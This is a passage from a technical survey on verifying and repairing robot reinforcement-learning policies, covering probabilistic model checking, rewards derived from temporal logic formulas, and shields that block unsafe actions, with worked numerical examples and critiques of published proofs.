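Small errors in transition probabilities matter most when the robot repeats a step many times. Suppose a model gives a patrol robot a 0.01 chance of finishing and a 0.0001 chance of falling at each step, and otherwise the robot continues. Its chance of falling before it finishes is 0.0001/0.0101, or about 1%. If the true chance of falling at each step is 0.0003, the result is 0.0003/0.0103, or about 2.9%. An error of 0.0002 in one transition changes the answer by nearly two percentage points because a patrol lasts about 100 steps and the robot can fall at any of them.

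In general, the result is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, as in the formula for the stairs. Engineers could use such a formula to see which estimates matter most, but Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues warn that it usually becomes very complex for non-trivial models.

### Repairing an unsafe policy

Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2018), in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*, describe an automated method that calculates the risk that a learned policy will damage the robot or its environment. If the risk is above a stated bound, the method automatically changes the policy until it complies. They compared several kinds of repair on artificially generated problems and report that their method was more effective than comparable ones.

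Their group had argued for this approach in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?* (2014). One alternative is to make safety an extra objective during learning, but the paper says this alone does not ensure safe behaviour everywhere. Other learning methods produce deterministic policies, which the paper describes as less flexible or less effective in practice.

The group tried the approach on two robot tasks. In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), the humanoid robot iCub had to reach for objects close to obstacles. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, then used model checking to find and correct unsafe behaviour.

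The second task was air hockey, which Pathak, Metta and colleagues describe in *Verification of Agents learning through Reinforcement*. A simulated robot arm learned to defend its goal, using discrete states and actions. It chose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\kappa Q(s,b)}}$$

The policy is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, and a larger $\kappa$ strengthens this preference. The next-state probabilities are estimates from simulation, so the risk bound applies to the simulator.

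Their repair works as follows:

1. Build the Markov chain and calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state, using PRISM or MRMC, another probabilistic model checker.
2. Use a tool called COMICS to find a counterexample.
3. Change the Q-values along the paths in the counterexample, on the principle that a state is worse the closer it leads to an unsafe one.
4. Tighten the bound slightly and repeat until the risk is below the required level.

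A counterexample to a probability limit is usually a set of paths rather than a single one. On the landing, the path from the start to the edge and down the stairs has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which does not exceed the 2% limit. The path that returns to the start once before the fall has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0016. Together they have probability 0.0216, which exceeds the limit and proves that the policy fails.

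For example, suppose a state has two actions, each with a Q-value of 2, and $\kappa$ is 1. The policy chooses each action half the time. If the repair lowers one value to 1, the policy chooses that action only about 27% of the time. Lowering the value further makes the action less likely, but its probability never reaches zero.

Pathak, Metta and colleagues acknowledge that repair can make a policy worse at its task, although they say their experiments show that it need not. A limit on falling does not prevent this, because a robot can satisfy it by staying at the start. Engineers therefore need a second requirement, such as a minimum probability of reaching the goal, which they can check on the same Markov chain.

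Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues developed a repair algorithm for larger models. An earlier method had treated repair as a single non-linear optimisation problem over all the adjustable probabilities, and they report that it failed even on very small systems. Their own algorithm is greedy, which means that it makes one local improvement at a time. It first calculates $p_s$ for every state. It then picks a state and shifts probability from its more dangerous next states to its safer ones, so that the new probabilities $P'$ satisfy

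$$\sum_{s'} P'(s,s')\,p_{s'} < \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{s'}$$

They proved that such a step, if it neither adds nor removes transitions, lowers the risk from at least one state and does not raise it from any other.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had learned to cross a square grid without entering "fatal" squares. The aim was to reduce the risk to 0.1%:

| Grid | States | Risk before | Risk after | Model checking | Total time |
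|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 2,305 | 15.9% | 0.1% | after every repair | 1.8 s |
| 256 × 256 | 65,537 | 13.0% | 0.0% | after every repair | 193 s |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 16.8% | 10.1% | after every repair | stopped at 2,700 s |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 16.8% | 0.0% | after every 20 repairs | 167 s |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,048,577 | 10.5% | 3.6% | after every 100 repairs | 407 s |

Model checking and choosing which state to repair next took nearly all the time. The repairs took a few thousandths of a second. Checking less often made the larger grids manageable, but the run with a million states ended at 3.6%, far above the target.

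The algorithm changes the probabilities in the Markov chain, but on a real robot engineers can change only the policy. If the available actions at the edge of the stairs carry fall risks of 0.2 and 0.05, a policy that mixes them can achieve any risk between those values, but not 0.01. So the range engineers allow for each probability has to reflect what the robot can do.

### Checking again after more learning

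A repaired policy is safe in the model only until the robot learns something new. Diana Gordon (2000) addressed this problem well before most other work on verifying learned policies. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* studies agents whose plans are finite-state automata and that adapt these plans through evolutionary learning, which tries small random changes and keeps the better ones. Engineers verify the plan before the agent starts work, and the agent verifies it again after every adaptation. If the check fails, the agent chooses a different change or repairs the plan.

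Her running example has two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover collects samples and hands them to the other, which takes them to the lander. The rovers' plans have two states each and the lander's has three, so the joint plan has up to 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and an agent in the field may have little time to check them all.

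Gordon reduced the work in two ways. First, she proved that some kinds of change always preserve certain classes of requirement, so the agent can skip the check. For example, if a change only removes options from a plan, every remaining sequence of actions was already allowed, so a prohibition that held before still holds. Adding an option, however, might break the prohibition. Second, for changes without a guarantee, she designed algorithms that recheck only the affected part of the plan. One of them was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything from scratch.

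Gordon's automata have no probabilities, and a Q-learning update rarely just removes an option. When the best action in a state changes, the robot loses one set of transitions and gains another. The theorem behind greedy repair suggests a partial substitute. If an update shifts probability only towards next states with a lower $p_s$, and adds or removes no transitions, it cannot increase the risk from any state. The agent could accept such updates without a full check and use model checking only for the rest. Unlike Gordon's method, this works only if the transition probabilities are correct.

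Raviv and colleagues alternate between training an agent by reinforcement learning and checking it. They use PRISM to calculate the agent's probability of reaching the goal. After a set number of training rounds, they also create a deterministic version of the policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and check it with a non-probabilistic model checker.

### Verifying an abstract policy first

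Engineers can also verify an abstract policy before the detailed learning starts. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) begin with a simplified MDP in which a whole room is one state and moving to the next room is one action. They use PRISM to find abstract policies that meet the requirements. The user picks one, and the learner may take only detailed actions that agree with it. For example, if the abstract policy says never to enter room A, the learner cannot step north when it is at the door of room A.

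Their main test was a simulated robot that collects flags in a building. Cameras watch four of the connections between rooms and halls, and detection ends the mission. The robot has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average:

$$P_{\geq 0.75}[\Diamond\,\text{goal}], \qquad R_{>2}[\Diamond\,\text{goal}]$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward that the robot collects before it reaches the goal. Mason and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward function can't express such requirements, because a learner maximises its reward rather than keeping it within a range.

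The full problem has 14,976 states and the abstract one has 448. That still leaves about 4 × 10⁹⁹ abstract policies, so Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 at random. PRISM found that 14 of them met both requirements. From those 14 they selected three that offered different trade-offs between safety and flags, and trained a learner under each:

| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Training episodes |
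|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

The learned policies matched the values PRISM had calculated for the abstract policies. The learner under policy C did better than the unrestricted learner on both measures, with far less training.

Restrictions can also slow learning. In a second test, a simulated system gave spoken prompts to help a person with dementia wash their hands. Mason and colleagues required it to call a caregiver in 5% to 20% of cases. The unrestricted learner needed a million episodes, but the restricted learners ran for 100 million. In many states the abstract policy did not let them give a prompt, which made it harder to learn which voice worked best. One restricted learner called the caregiver in 18% of cases, while PRISM had calculated 17%. Mason and colleagues attribute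 the difference to incomplete training.

Incomplete training can cause much larger differences. The abstract model of the building assumes that the robot passes each camera where it is hardest to see, but the robot has to learn to do this. Between rooms C and E, the chance of detection is 7% at the best point and 21% in direct view. The robot's chance of going through and back undetected is therefore 0.93² ≈ 86% at the best point, but only 0.79² ≈ 62% in direct view. A half-trained robot can thus fail the 75% requirement while following an abstract policy that meets it.

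Mason and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learner finding an optimal policy. They also write that the robot can explore without violating any constraint, which is too strong because the proof covers only the fully trained policy. To cover training too, the abstract model would have to use the worst detection probability at each doorway, and fewer abstract policies would then pass verification.

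The method also assumes that the engineers know the building's layout and the best detection probabilities in advance. Mason and colleagues left for future work how to update the abstract model when the robot's observations contradict it.

### Large and continuous state spaces

All these methods need a finite list of states, and the list grows quickly. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Dividing each of these into 20 bands gives 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, states. The largest grid that Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues tried to repair had about a million states. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, noted that the computation needed for model checking typically grows exponentially with the size of the system. They considered it unrealistic to expect to verify every part of an autonomous system, and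 favoured monitoring the system as it runs.

Dividing a continuous quantity into bands also makes the model inaccurate. Suppose a robot moves 4 cm per step along a corridor that engineers have divided into 10 cm cells. If the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, it has a 40% chance of leaving at the next step, so a Markov chain would use 0.4 as the probability of leaving. The chain then gives a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance that the robot is still in the same cell after three steps, although by then it has moved 12 cm and must have left. The chain also gives a 16% chance that the robot enters a new cell on one step and leaves it on the next, which is impossible because two steps cover only 8 cm.

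A checker that uses this chain can therefore reject a safe policy or accept an unsafe one. Smaller cells reduce the error but increase the number of states. The result is sound only if the model includes every move possible from anywhere in a cell, or if the method works with continuous states directly.

### What later tools can check

Later tools have made it easier to check policies represented by neural networks. Gross and Spieker treat the network as a black box. Their program starts in the initial state, queries the network for the actions it might take, adds the states those actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM. The method works with any number of layers and neurons, but the policy must choose its action from the current state alone.

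They tested it on simplified games and compared the full policy with a greedy version that always takes the most likely action:

| Game and question | States: greedy | States: full | Probability: greedy | Probability: full | Time for full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 123 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 8,192 | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |
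| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |

In Crazy Climber, the greedy version of the policy never hits a falling object, but the full policy is certain to hit one eventually. Over unlimited time, even a small chance of a bad action can add up to certainty. A check of the greedy version, such as the one by Raviv and colleagues, is therefore valid only if the robot also runs that version.

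In all three games, the model built from the full policy had as many states as the complete MDP, even though it included only the states that the policy can reach. A policy that gives every action some probability, however small, can reach almost any state. Building the model took nearly all the time. At the rate for Crazy Climber, a model with a million states would take about nine hours.

The states must also still be discrete. In Avoidance, one agent and two obstacles move on a grid. Its 15,625 states equal 25³, the number that three objects on 25 squares would produce. One more obstacle would then raise the number to 390,625. Gross and Spieker have largely removed the limit on network size, but the number of states is still limited.

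Researchers have also extended repair to neural networks. Boetius and Leue (2024) repair deep reinforcement learning agents using counterexamples and safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate how dangerous a situation or action is. They distinguish this from safe reinforcement learning because they start with an existing agent and make it safe. A critic can be wrong, so its estimates cannot prove that a repaired policy is safe.

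Some newer methods first search for failures by running the policy from many generated situations. When the policy fails, they identify the decision that caused the failure and change the policy to correct it. They then verify whether any unsafe run remains. The search can work in continuous state spaces and find faults with little computation, but only the final verification can show that none are left, and this verification becomes harder as the state space grows.

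## Learning from tasks written in temporal logic

Engineers can write a task as a temporal logic formula and derive the reward from it, instead of checking the policy after training. LTLMoP also starts from a formula, but it relies on stated assumptions about the environment, whereas a reinforcement learner can learn the effects of the robot's actions by trial and error.

### Why a reward on the current state is not enough

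Suppose a robot must visit the dock $D$ and the laboratory $L$ again and again, and never enter the stairwell $S$:

$$\Box\Diamond D \wedge \Box\Diamond L \wedge \Box\neg S$$

The dock and the laboratory are at opposite ends of a corridor, with three cells between them. The stairwell opens off the middle cell. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the dock or in the laboratory, it does best by staying in one of them. Rewarding only arrivals doesn't help, because the robot can step out of the dock and back in to get 1 every two steps, while travelling from end to end gets it 1 every four.

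No other reward based on the robot's location would fix this. In a finite MDP whose rewards depend only on the current state and action, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. In the middle cell, such a policy always sends the robot toward the dock or always toward the laboratory. If the motors work perfectly, the robot can't keep visiting both. The right move depends on where the robot has just been, which can't be determined from its current cell alone.

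### Adding an automaton to the state

A small automaton can keep this record. It reads the label of each cell the robot enters and changes state as follows:

| Automaton state | At the dock | In the laboratory | In the corridor | In the stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock next | Laboratory next | Dock next | Dock next | Failed |
| Laboratory next | Laboratory next | Round complete | Laboratory next | Failed |
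| Round complete | Laboratory next | Dock next | Dock next | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters "round complete" infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of rule is a *Büchi automaton*, and "round complete" is its accepting state. Manganaris and colleagues note that every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton over infinite runs, though some formulas need a more complicated type.

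The *product* of the MDP and the automaton is a new MDP. Each of its states is a pair $(s,q)$ of a robot state and an automaton state. Suppose action $a$ takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. If $L(s')$ is the label of the new robot state and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule, the product makes the move

$$(s,q) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} \big(s',\,\delta(q,L(s'))\big)$$

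with the same probability, and no other moves are possible.

Pairing the six locations with the four automaton states gives 24 states. "Middle cell, dock next" and "middle cell, laboratory next" are now different states, so a policy can turn left in one and right in the other. The learner can receive a reward of 1 whenever the automaton enters "round complete". The robot then earns 1 every eight steps by shuttling along the corridor and nothing by parking. Once it enters the stairwell, it can never earn another reward.

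Ordinary Q-learning applies to the product because the reward and the next state depend only on the current pair and the action. The counter of steps since the last shift served the same purpose in the gearbox example. The learner only has to recognise the labels and update the automaton as the robot moves. It doesn't have to build the product in advance, and it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

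### Rewards from Rabin automata

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, derived rewards for any LTL formula. They used deterministic Rabin automata because deterministic Büchi automata can't express some tasks, such as eventually staying at the dock forever. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets $(G_i, B_i)$ and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. For the dock task, $G$ would contain the state "at the dock" and $B$ the state "away from the dock".

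Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function, with a positive reward in $G_i$, a penalty in $B_i$ and zero elsewhere, and learned one policy for each. They assumed a finite MDP in which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Their theorem states that at least one of the learned policies will satisfy the formula with probability 1 if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They left open whether the method maximises the probability of satisfying the formula when no policy can do so with probability 1.

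In a grid-world test by Sadigh and colleagues, a simulated agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. When the agent tried to move to the upper right, it went right or up with probability 0.4 each and stayed in place with probability 0.2. The product of the grid model and the automaton had 150 states. The agent took random actions for 600 trials, with the automaton reset every 200 steps, and Sadigh and colleagues report that learning converged to a satisfying policy. Their algorithm estimates transition probabilities by counting, and it pools the counts from all product states that share a grid cell because the automaton doesn't affect how the agent moves.

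Hahn and colleagues disproved the theorem in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by constructing an MDP and a task with two Rabin pairs. Some policy satisfies the task with probability 1, but the policies that are optimal for either pair's reward do not.

For example, suppose a lift takes a robot at random to one of two floors, which the robot then can't leave. On the first floor the robot can satisfy only the first pair, and on the second floor only the second pair. A policy that behaves correctly on both floors always succeeds. But learning with either pair's reward gives the robot no reward for correct behaviour on the other floor, so each learned policy may fail half the time. The proof by Sadigh and colleagues relies on a proposition, stated without proof, that a single pair must account for success wherever the robot ends up.

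Hahn and colleagues also found that, with a single Büchi condition, a learner that maximises its average reward per step can prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the condition. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each round it completes. A round takes 10 steps on its own floor and 2 steps on another floor, but the lift between them has a 50% chance of jamming permanently. Staying never fails and earns 0.1 per step. Taking the lift earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per step on average, so the learner prefers it.

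One remedy is to give a reward at most once per run. For example, each completed round could end the run with probability 0.01 and give a reward of 1 when it does. A robot that keeps completing rounds is then certain to receive the reward eventually, however slow the rounds are. The expected reward is 1 for staying and 0.5 for taking the lift, so the learner stays.

The probability of ending the run also has to be small enough. Suppose one route has a 0.001 chance of jamming the robot in every round, so that it is certain to jam eventually. Another carries a single risk of 0.2 at the beginning and none afterwards. The second route succeeds with probability 0.8 and the first with probability 0. With an ending probability of 0.01, however, the first route is worth

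$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.91$$

and the learner chooses it over the second, which is worth 0.8. With an ending probability of 0.0001, the value of the first route falls to about 0.09, and the learner chooses correctly. The engineers can't tell which setting is small enough without knowing how rare the jams are.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes this as a common pattern, in which methods replace the LTL task with a substitute that has extra parameters and agrees with the task only in a limit the parameters can't reach. For a particular MDP, a finite setting may be enough, as it is here. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), for instance, requires a discount factor sufficiently close to 1.

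Software can help find faulty reward schemes. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) combines reinforcement learning algorithms with a probabilistic model checker. A designer can use it to learn a policy for a small PRISM model and then check whether the policy satisfies the original task.

### Learning without estimating a model

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) used Q-learning without estimating transition probabilities, so it describes its algorithm as the first model-free one for LTL tasks. It also replaced the Rabin automaton, whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, with a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*. The latter has a simpler acceptance condition and is much smaller for some formulas.

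The automaton has an initial part and an accepting part, and it can jump nondeterministically from the first to the second. For the task of eventually staying at the dock forever, the jump amounts to a guess that the robot will not leave the dock again. After the jump, the automaton is deterministic. It remains in its accepting state while the robot is at the dock and rejects the run if the robot leaves. The learner has to find out when to make the jump.

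Hasanbeig and colleagues assume a finite MDP with unknown probabilities. They claim that maximising the expected reward is equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula, even when that probability is below 1. Alongside Q-learning, they estimate this probability by value iteration over the part of the state space that matters to the task. They tested the method on numerical examples and report that it needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing approaches.

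Their definition says a policy "satisfies" a formula if it does so with any probability above zero, so a guarantee of finding such a policy is weak. The claim about the maximum probability is the important one, and it holds only if the reward avoids the problem with the lift. A smaller automaton doesn't solve that problem, which comes from giving more reward for more frequent visits.

### What convergence does and does not guarantee

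For a finite MDP and a suitable reward, the usual guarantee is that learning converges to a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. That maximum may still be low. If the only way to the laboratory has a 30% chance of ending in the stairwell, even an optimal policy will fail on at least 30% of its runs.

Convergence doesn't keep the robot safe during learning either. The automaton marks the stairwell as a failure, but a learner that starts without a model discovers which actions lead there by taking them. Sadigh and colleagues reset the automaton after each violation so that training could continue. A violation does no damage in simulation, but a physical robot that falls down the stairs may break. Shields computed from temporal logic were one way to address this problem.

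As with ordinary Q-learning, the convergence proofs no longer apply once a neural network replaces the table, although the same reward may still work well in practice.

### How many samples are enough

Convergence in the limit does not show when to stop. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) aimed for a guarantee after a finite number of steps. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is within a chosen error of the best possible.

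Their algorithm estimates the MDP and forms its product with a Rabin automaton. It then looks for groups of states in which the robot can remain forever while meeting the acceptance condition. The probability of satisfying the task is the probability of reaching such a group. The planner treats all states with too few observations as a single state worth reaching. In each round, it therefore either produces a nearly optimal policy or has a good chance of sending the robot to a state where it needs more data.

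The theorem requires a time horizon $T$ within which the optimal policy comes close to its eventual probability of success. If $U^f(v,T)$ is the probability that policy $f$ reaches a suitable group from state $v$ within $T$ steps, and $U^*(v)$ is the best eventual probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\left|U^f(v,T) - U^*(v)\right| \leq 3\epsilon$$

The number of steps is polynomial in the size of the MDP, $T$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. A larger automaton slows planning but doesn't by itself increase the number of samples. However, a more complicated task may need a longer horizon.

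Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on a simulated robot in a 10 × 10 grid with pavement, grass, gravel and sand. The robot had to visit three surveillance cells in order, repeatedly, while avoiding unsafe cells. A move succeeded with probability 0.9 to 0.95 on pavement and 0.75 to 0.8 on sand. With an allowed error of 0.01, 95% confidence and $T = 50$, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 155,089 steps. At one step per second, a real robot would need about 43 hours. The algorithm may also restart the robot in a random state when an action seems to leave it stuck, so someone would have to carry a real robot to its new position.

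The proof assumes that the learner has identified which transitions are possible. A transition too rare to have occurred can invalidate the result. Suppose a robot can patrol either of two halls and must never fall. In the first hall, it cannot fall. In the second, a loose tile gives it a $10^{-7}$ chance of falling at each step. Over unlimited time, a robot in the second hall is certain to fall, so the probability of satisfying the task is 1 in the first hall and 0 in the second.

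After a million steps in the second hall, the robot still has about a 90% chance of not having fallen. If it has not fallen, the data from the two halls look the same, and a learner can only guess which hall it is in. More steps would reveal this tile, but for any fixed number of steps, a tile could be loose enough to matter and still be too stable to detect in that many steps, so no sample size works for every possible environment.

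*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved the general result that an LTL task is PAC-learnable with an efficient number of samples if and only if it is *finitary*. A task is finitary if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. The limit holds even if the learner can use a simulator to try any action in any state any number of times. Alur, Bansal and colleagues also proved, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications in general.

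A time limit removes the difficulty. If the robot only has to avoid falling for 1,000 steps, the loose tile causes a fall with a probability of about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong hall hardly matters. Knowing a minimum transition probability can also help. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, trying an action about 3,000 times is enough to observe any particular outcome with 95% confidence. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm for reachability tasks that assumed such a minimum. A minimum is hard to justify for a robot, however, because rare failures are often ones that nobody has thought of.

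### Rewards that measure the margin

LTL rewards do not distinguish near success from complete failure. The robustness value of STL can be a more informative reward. For a condition such as $f(s) < c$, the robustness is $c - f(s)$, the margin by which the condition holds. For "and" and "always", the robustness is the smallest of the margins they cover, and for "or" and "eventually" it is the largest.

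Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted Q-learning to this measure. They assume a finite grid with unknown transition probabilities and a restricted set of formulas with time limits. Since a time window can depend on earlier positions, each learning state is a short history of $\tau$ positions instead of a single one. They also had to turn a maximum or minimum over time into a sum of rewards, because Q-learning maximises sums. For a task of the form "eventually $\phi$ within $T$ steps", they used the approximation

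$$\max(x_1,\ldots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i}$$

and gave a reward of $e^{\beta r}$ at each step, where $r$ is the robustness of $\phi$ over the latest history. A larger $\beta$ makes the approximation closer.

In Aksaray and colleagues' second simulation, an agent had to visit two regions of a 4 × 4 grid, each at least once in every window of three time points. Representing states as histories of the agent's positions increased their number from 16 to 676. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained for robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 test runs, compared with 73.2% for the policy trained directly for the probability of satisfaction. They explain that robustness gives partial credit, which guides the learner towards success, whereas the other reward is the same for a near miss as for a complete failure.

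Their theory is less convincing. They claim that the expected robustness of the optimal policy for the substitute reward is at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(T-\tau+2)$ below the best possible. The proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected logarithm of the reward, which isn't true in general. For example, with $\beta = 50$ and a task of reaching a region within seven steps, the bound is about 0.04. One policy always achieves a robustness of 0.9. A riskier one achieves 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its average is 0. Because $e^{50}$ is about 148 times $e^{45}$, the riskier policy has a higher expected substitute reward, even if the cautious one collects its reward at all eight time points. The loss in expected robustness is then at least 0.9.

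For "always" tasks, the reward is $-e^{-\beta r}$, which weights the worst runs most heavily and so favours caution. The Q-learning convergence theorem does not cover the experiments, because the learning rates, $0.95^k$ in episode $k$, have a finite sum. The success rates were measured in simulation and are not proven.

### A robot arm that learned from a formula

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness to train a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. They designed a language called truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which has a robustness value like STL but doesn't require a time limit for every operator. With $\mathcal{U}$ for "until", the task was

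$$\begin{aligned}&\Box\neg(\text{table} \vee \text{toaster}) \wedge \Diamond\,\text{slot} \\ &\wedge (\text{gripper closed}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{slot}) \wedge \Box(\text{slot} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\Box\,\text{gripper open})\end{aligned}$$

The robot had to avoid hitting the table or the toaster, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until it got there and open afterwards. The learner worked directly with continuous joint angles and speeds, and received the robustness of the whole attempt as a single reward at the end.

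Since the reward is the smallest of several margins, it directs learning to the part of the task that is going worst. If an arm ends 15 cm inside the goal region but passes an obstacle with only 3 cm to spare, its reward is 3 cm, and the arm can raise it only by passing farther from the obstacle. This works only if the margins are on comparable scales. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper position by hand, because it ran from 0 to 100 while distances used other units.

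Training took 80 updates of 10 six-second attempts each, or about 80 minutes of movement. The learned policy then succeeded in all 10 test trials. A policy trained with a reward designed and tuned by hand failed to learn when to open the gripper. In simulation, a well-tuned reward did about as well as robustness on a simple reaching task, but robustness was clearly better when the arm had to visit three goals in order.

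Li and colleagues don't prove that learning converges. A positive robustness value shows that a particular attempt satisfied the formula, but ten successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 26%. During training, they removed the toaster and penalized the arm for passing through the space where the toaster would have been. The learner therefore still had to make the mistakes that the formula prohibited in order to learn from them.

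### Temporal logic rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing both kinds of reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the average reward per step, which removes the need to choose a discount factor. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) addresses the problem that Aksaray and colleagues had studied. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) connects STL with reward machines, which are automata that output rewards.

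Robot policies have moved from tables to deep neural networks. Temporal logic remains useful for describing a long task precisely to these networks and generating a reward for it. Manganaris and colleagues treat learning from a specification and verifying the learned policy as separate stages. In *Towards verifiable and safe model-free reinforcement learning*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate write that successful use of reinforcement learning in safety-critical settings "is yet to be achieved", and that one main reason is the lack of formal ways to state and guarantee requirements.

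## Shields that block unsafe actions during learning

A robot that learns from temporal logic rewards still has to make mistakes to learn which behavior violates the formula. Engineers can prevent these mistakes by putting another component between the learner and the motors. The Simplex architecture does this by switching from an advanced, unverified controller to a simple, verified one when the robot is about to leave the states from which the simple controller can keep it safe.

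The proof only has to cover the fallback controller and the switching logic, so the advanced controller can be a neural network that is still learning. The hard part is working out when to switch.

### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot moves along cells 0 to 4 of a track, and cell 5 is a ledge. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step the controller raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the robot then moves forward at the new speed.

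In cell 4 at speed 2, the robot will go over the ledge even if it brakes, because braking only reduces its speed to 1. It can still recover from every other combination of cell and speed. For example, in cell 3 at speed 2, it can brake and arrive in cell 4 at speed 1, then brake again and stop there.

A robot in cell 2 reaches the lost state if it stays at speed 2 or accelerates from 1 to 2. A rule that checks only one step ahead for the ledge permits both actions because cell 4 is solid floor, but on the next step every action ends in a fall. Banning cell 4 altogether would prevent the fall but also keep the robot out of a cell where it can safely stop.

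A Simplex fallback that brakes at every step can rescue the robot from all the recoverable states. If the fallback instead needs one step to react before it brakes, a robot at speed 2 travels three more cells before it stops, so the fallback can rescue it only from cells 0 and 1. The switch would have to intervene much earlier, even though a quicker controller could still save the robot.

### From a specification to a shield

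In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues avoid this dependence on one fallback by considering every possible way of controlling the robot. They adapt the shield from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Before learning starts, an algorithm computes the shield from a specification and an abstraction of the environment.

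The specification must be a *safety specification*, meaning that any violation happens after a finite number of steps and nothing the robot does later can undo it. Examples are "never go over the ledge" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "Eventually reach the dock" is not a safety specification, because a robot that hasn't arrived may still arrive. This kind of shield can therefore stop a robot from doing harm but can't make it finish its task. Software translates the specification into an automaton with an error state.

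The abstraction is a second automaton that describes what the robot may observe after each action. It contains no probabilities and can be small even if the real system has infinitely many states. But it must be conservative, meaning that it must allow every sequence of actions and observations that can occur in reality.

The algorithm combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment chooses an observation and then the system chooses an action. The system loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state, and wins if the environment makes a move that the abstraction excludes.

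The *winning region* $W$ contains the states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It is the safe set of this finite game. To find it, the algorithm starts with all states except the error states and removes every state in which each action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes. If $g$ is the current game state, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta$ the transition rule of the game, the shield allows the actions

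$$\{a \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$$

The robot near the ledge has 15 states, each a combination of cell and speed. The first pass removes cell 4 at speed 2. The second pass removes nothing, because each of the 14 remaining states has an action that keeps the robot within them. These 14 states form the winning region, where the shield blocks seven actions. The one-step lookahead rule blocks five of them but allows the two that lead to cell 4 at speed 2.

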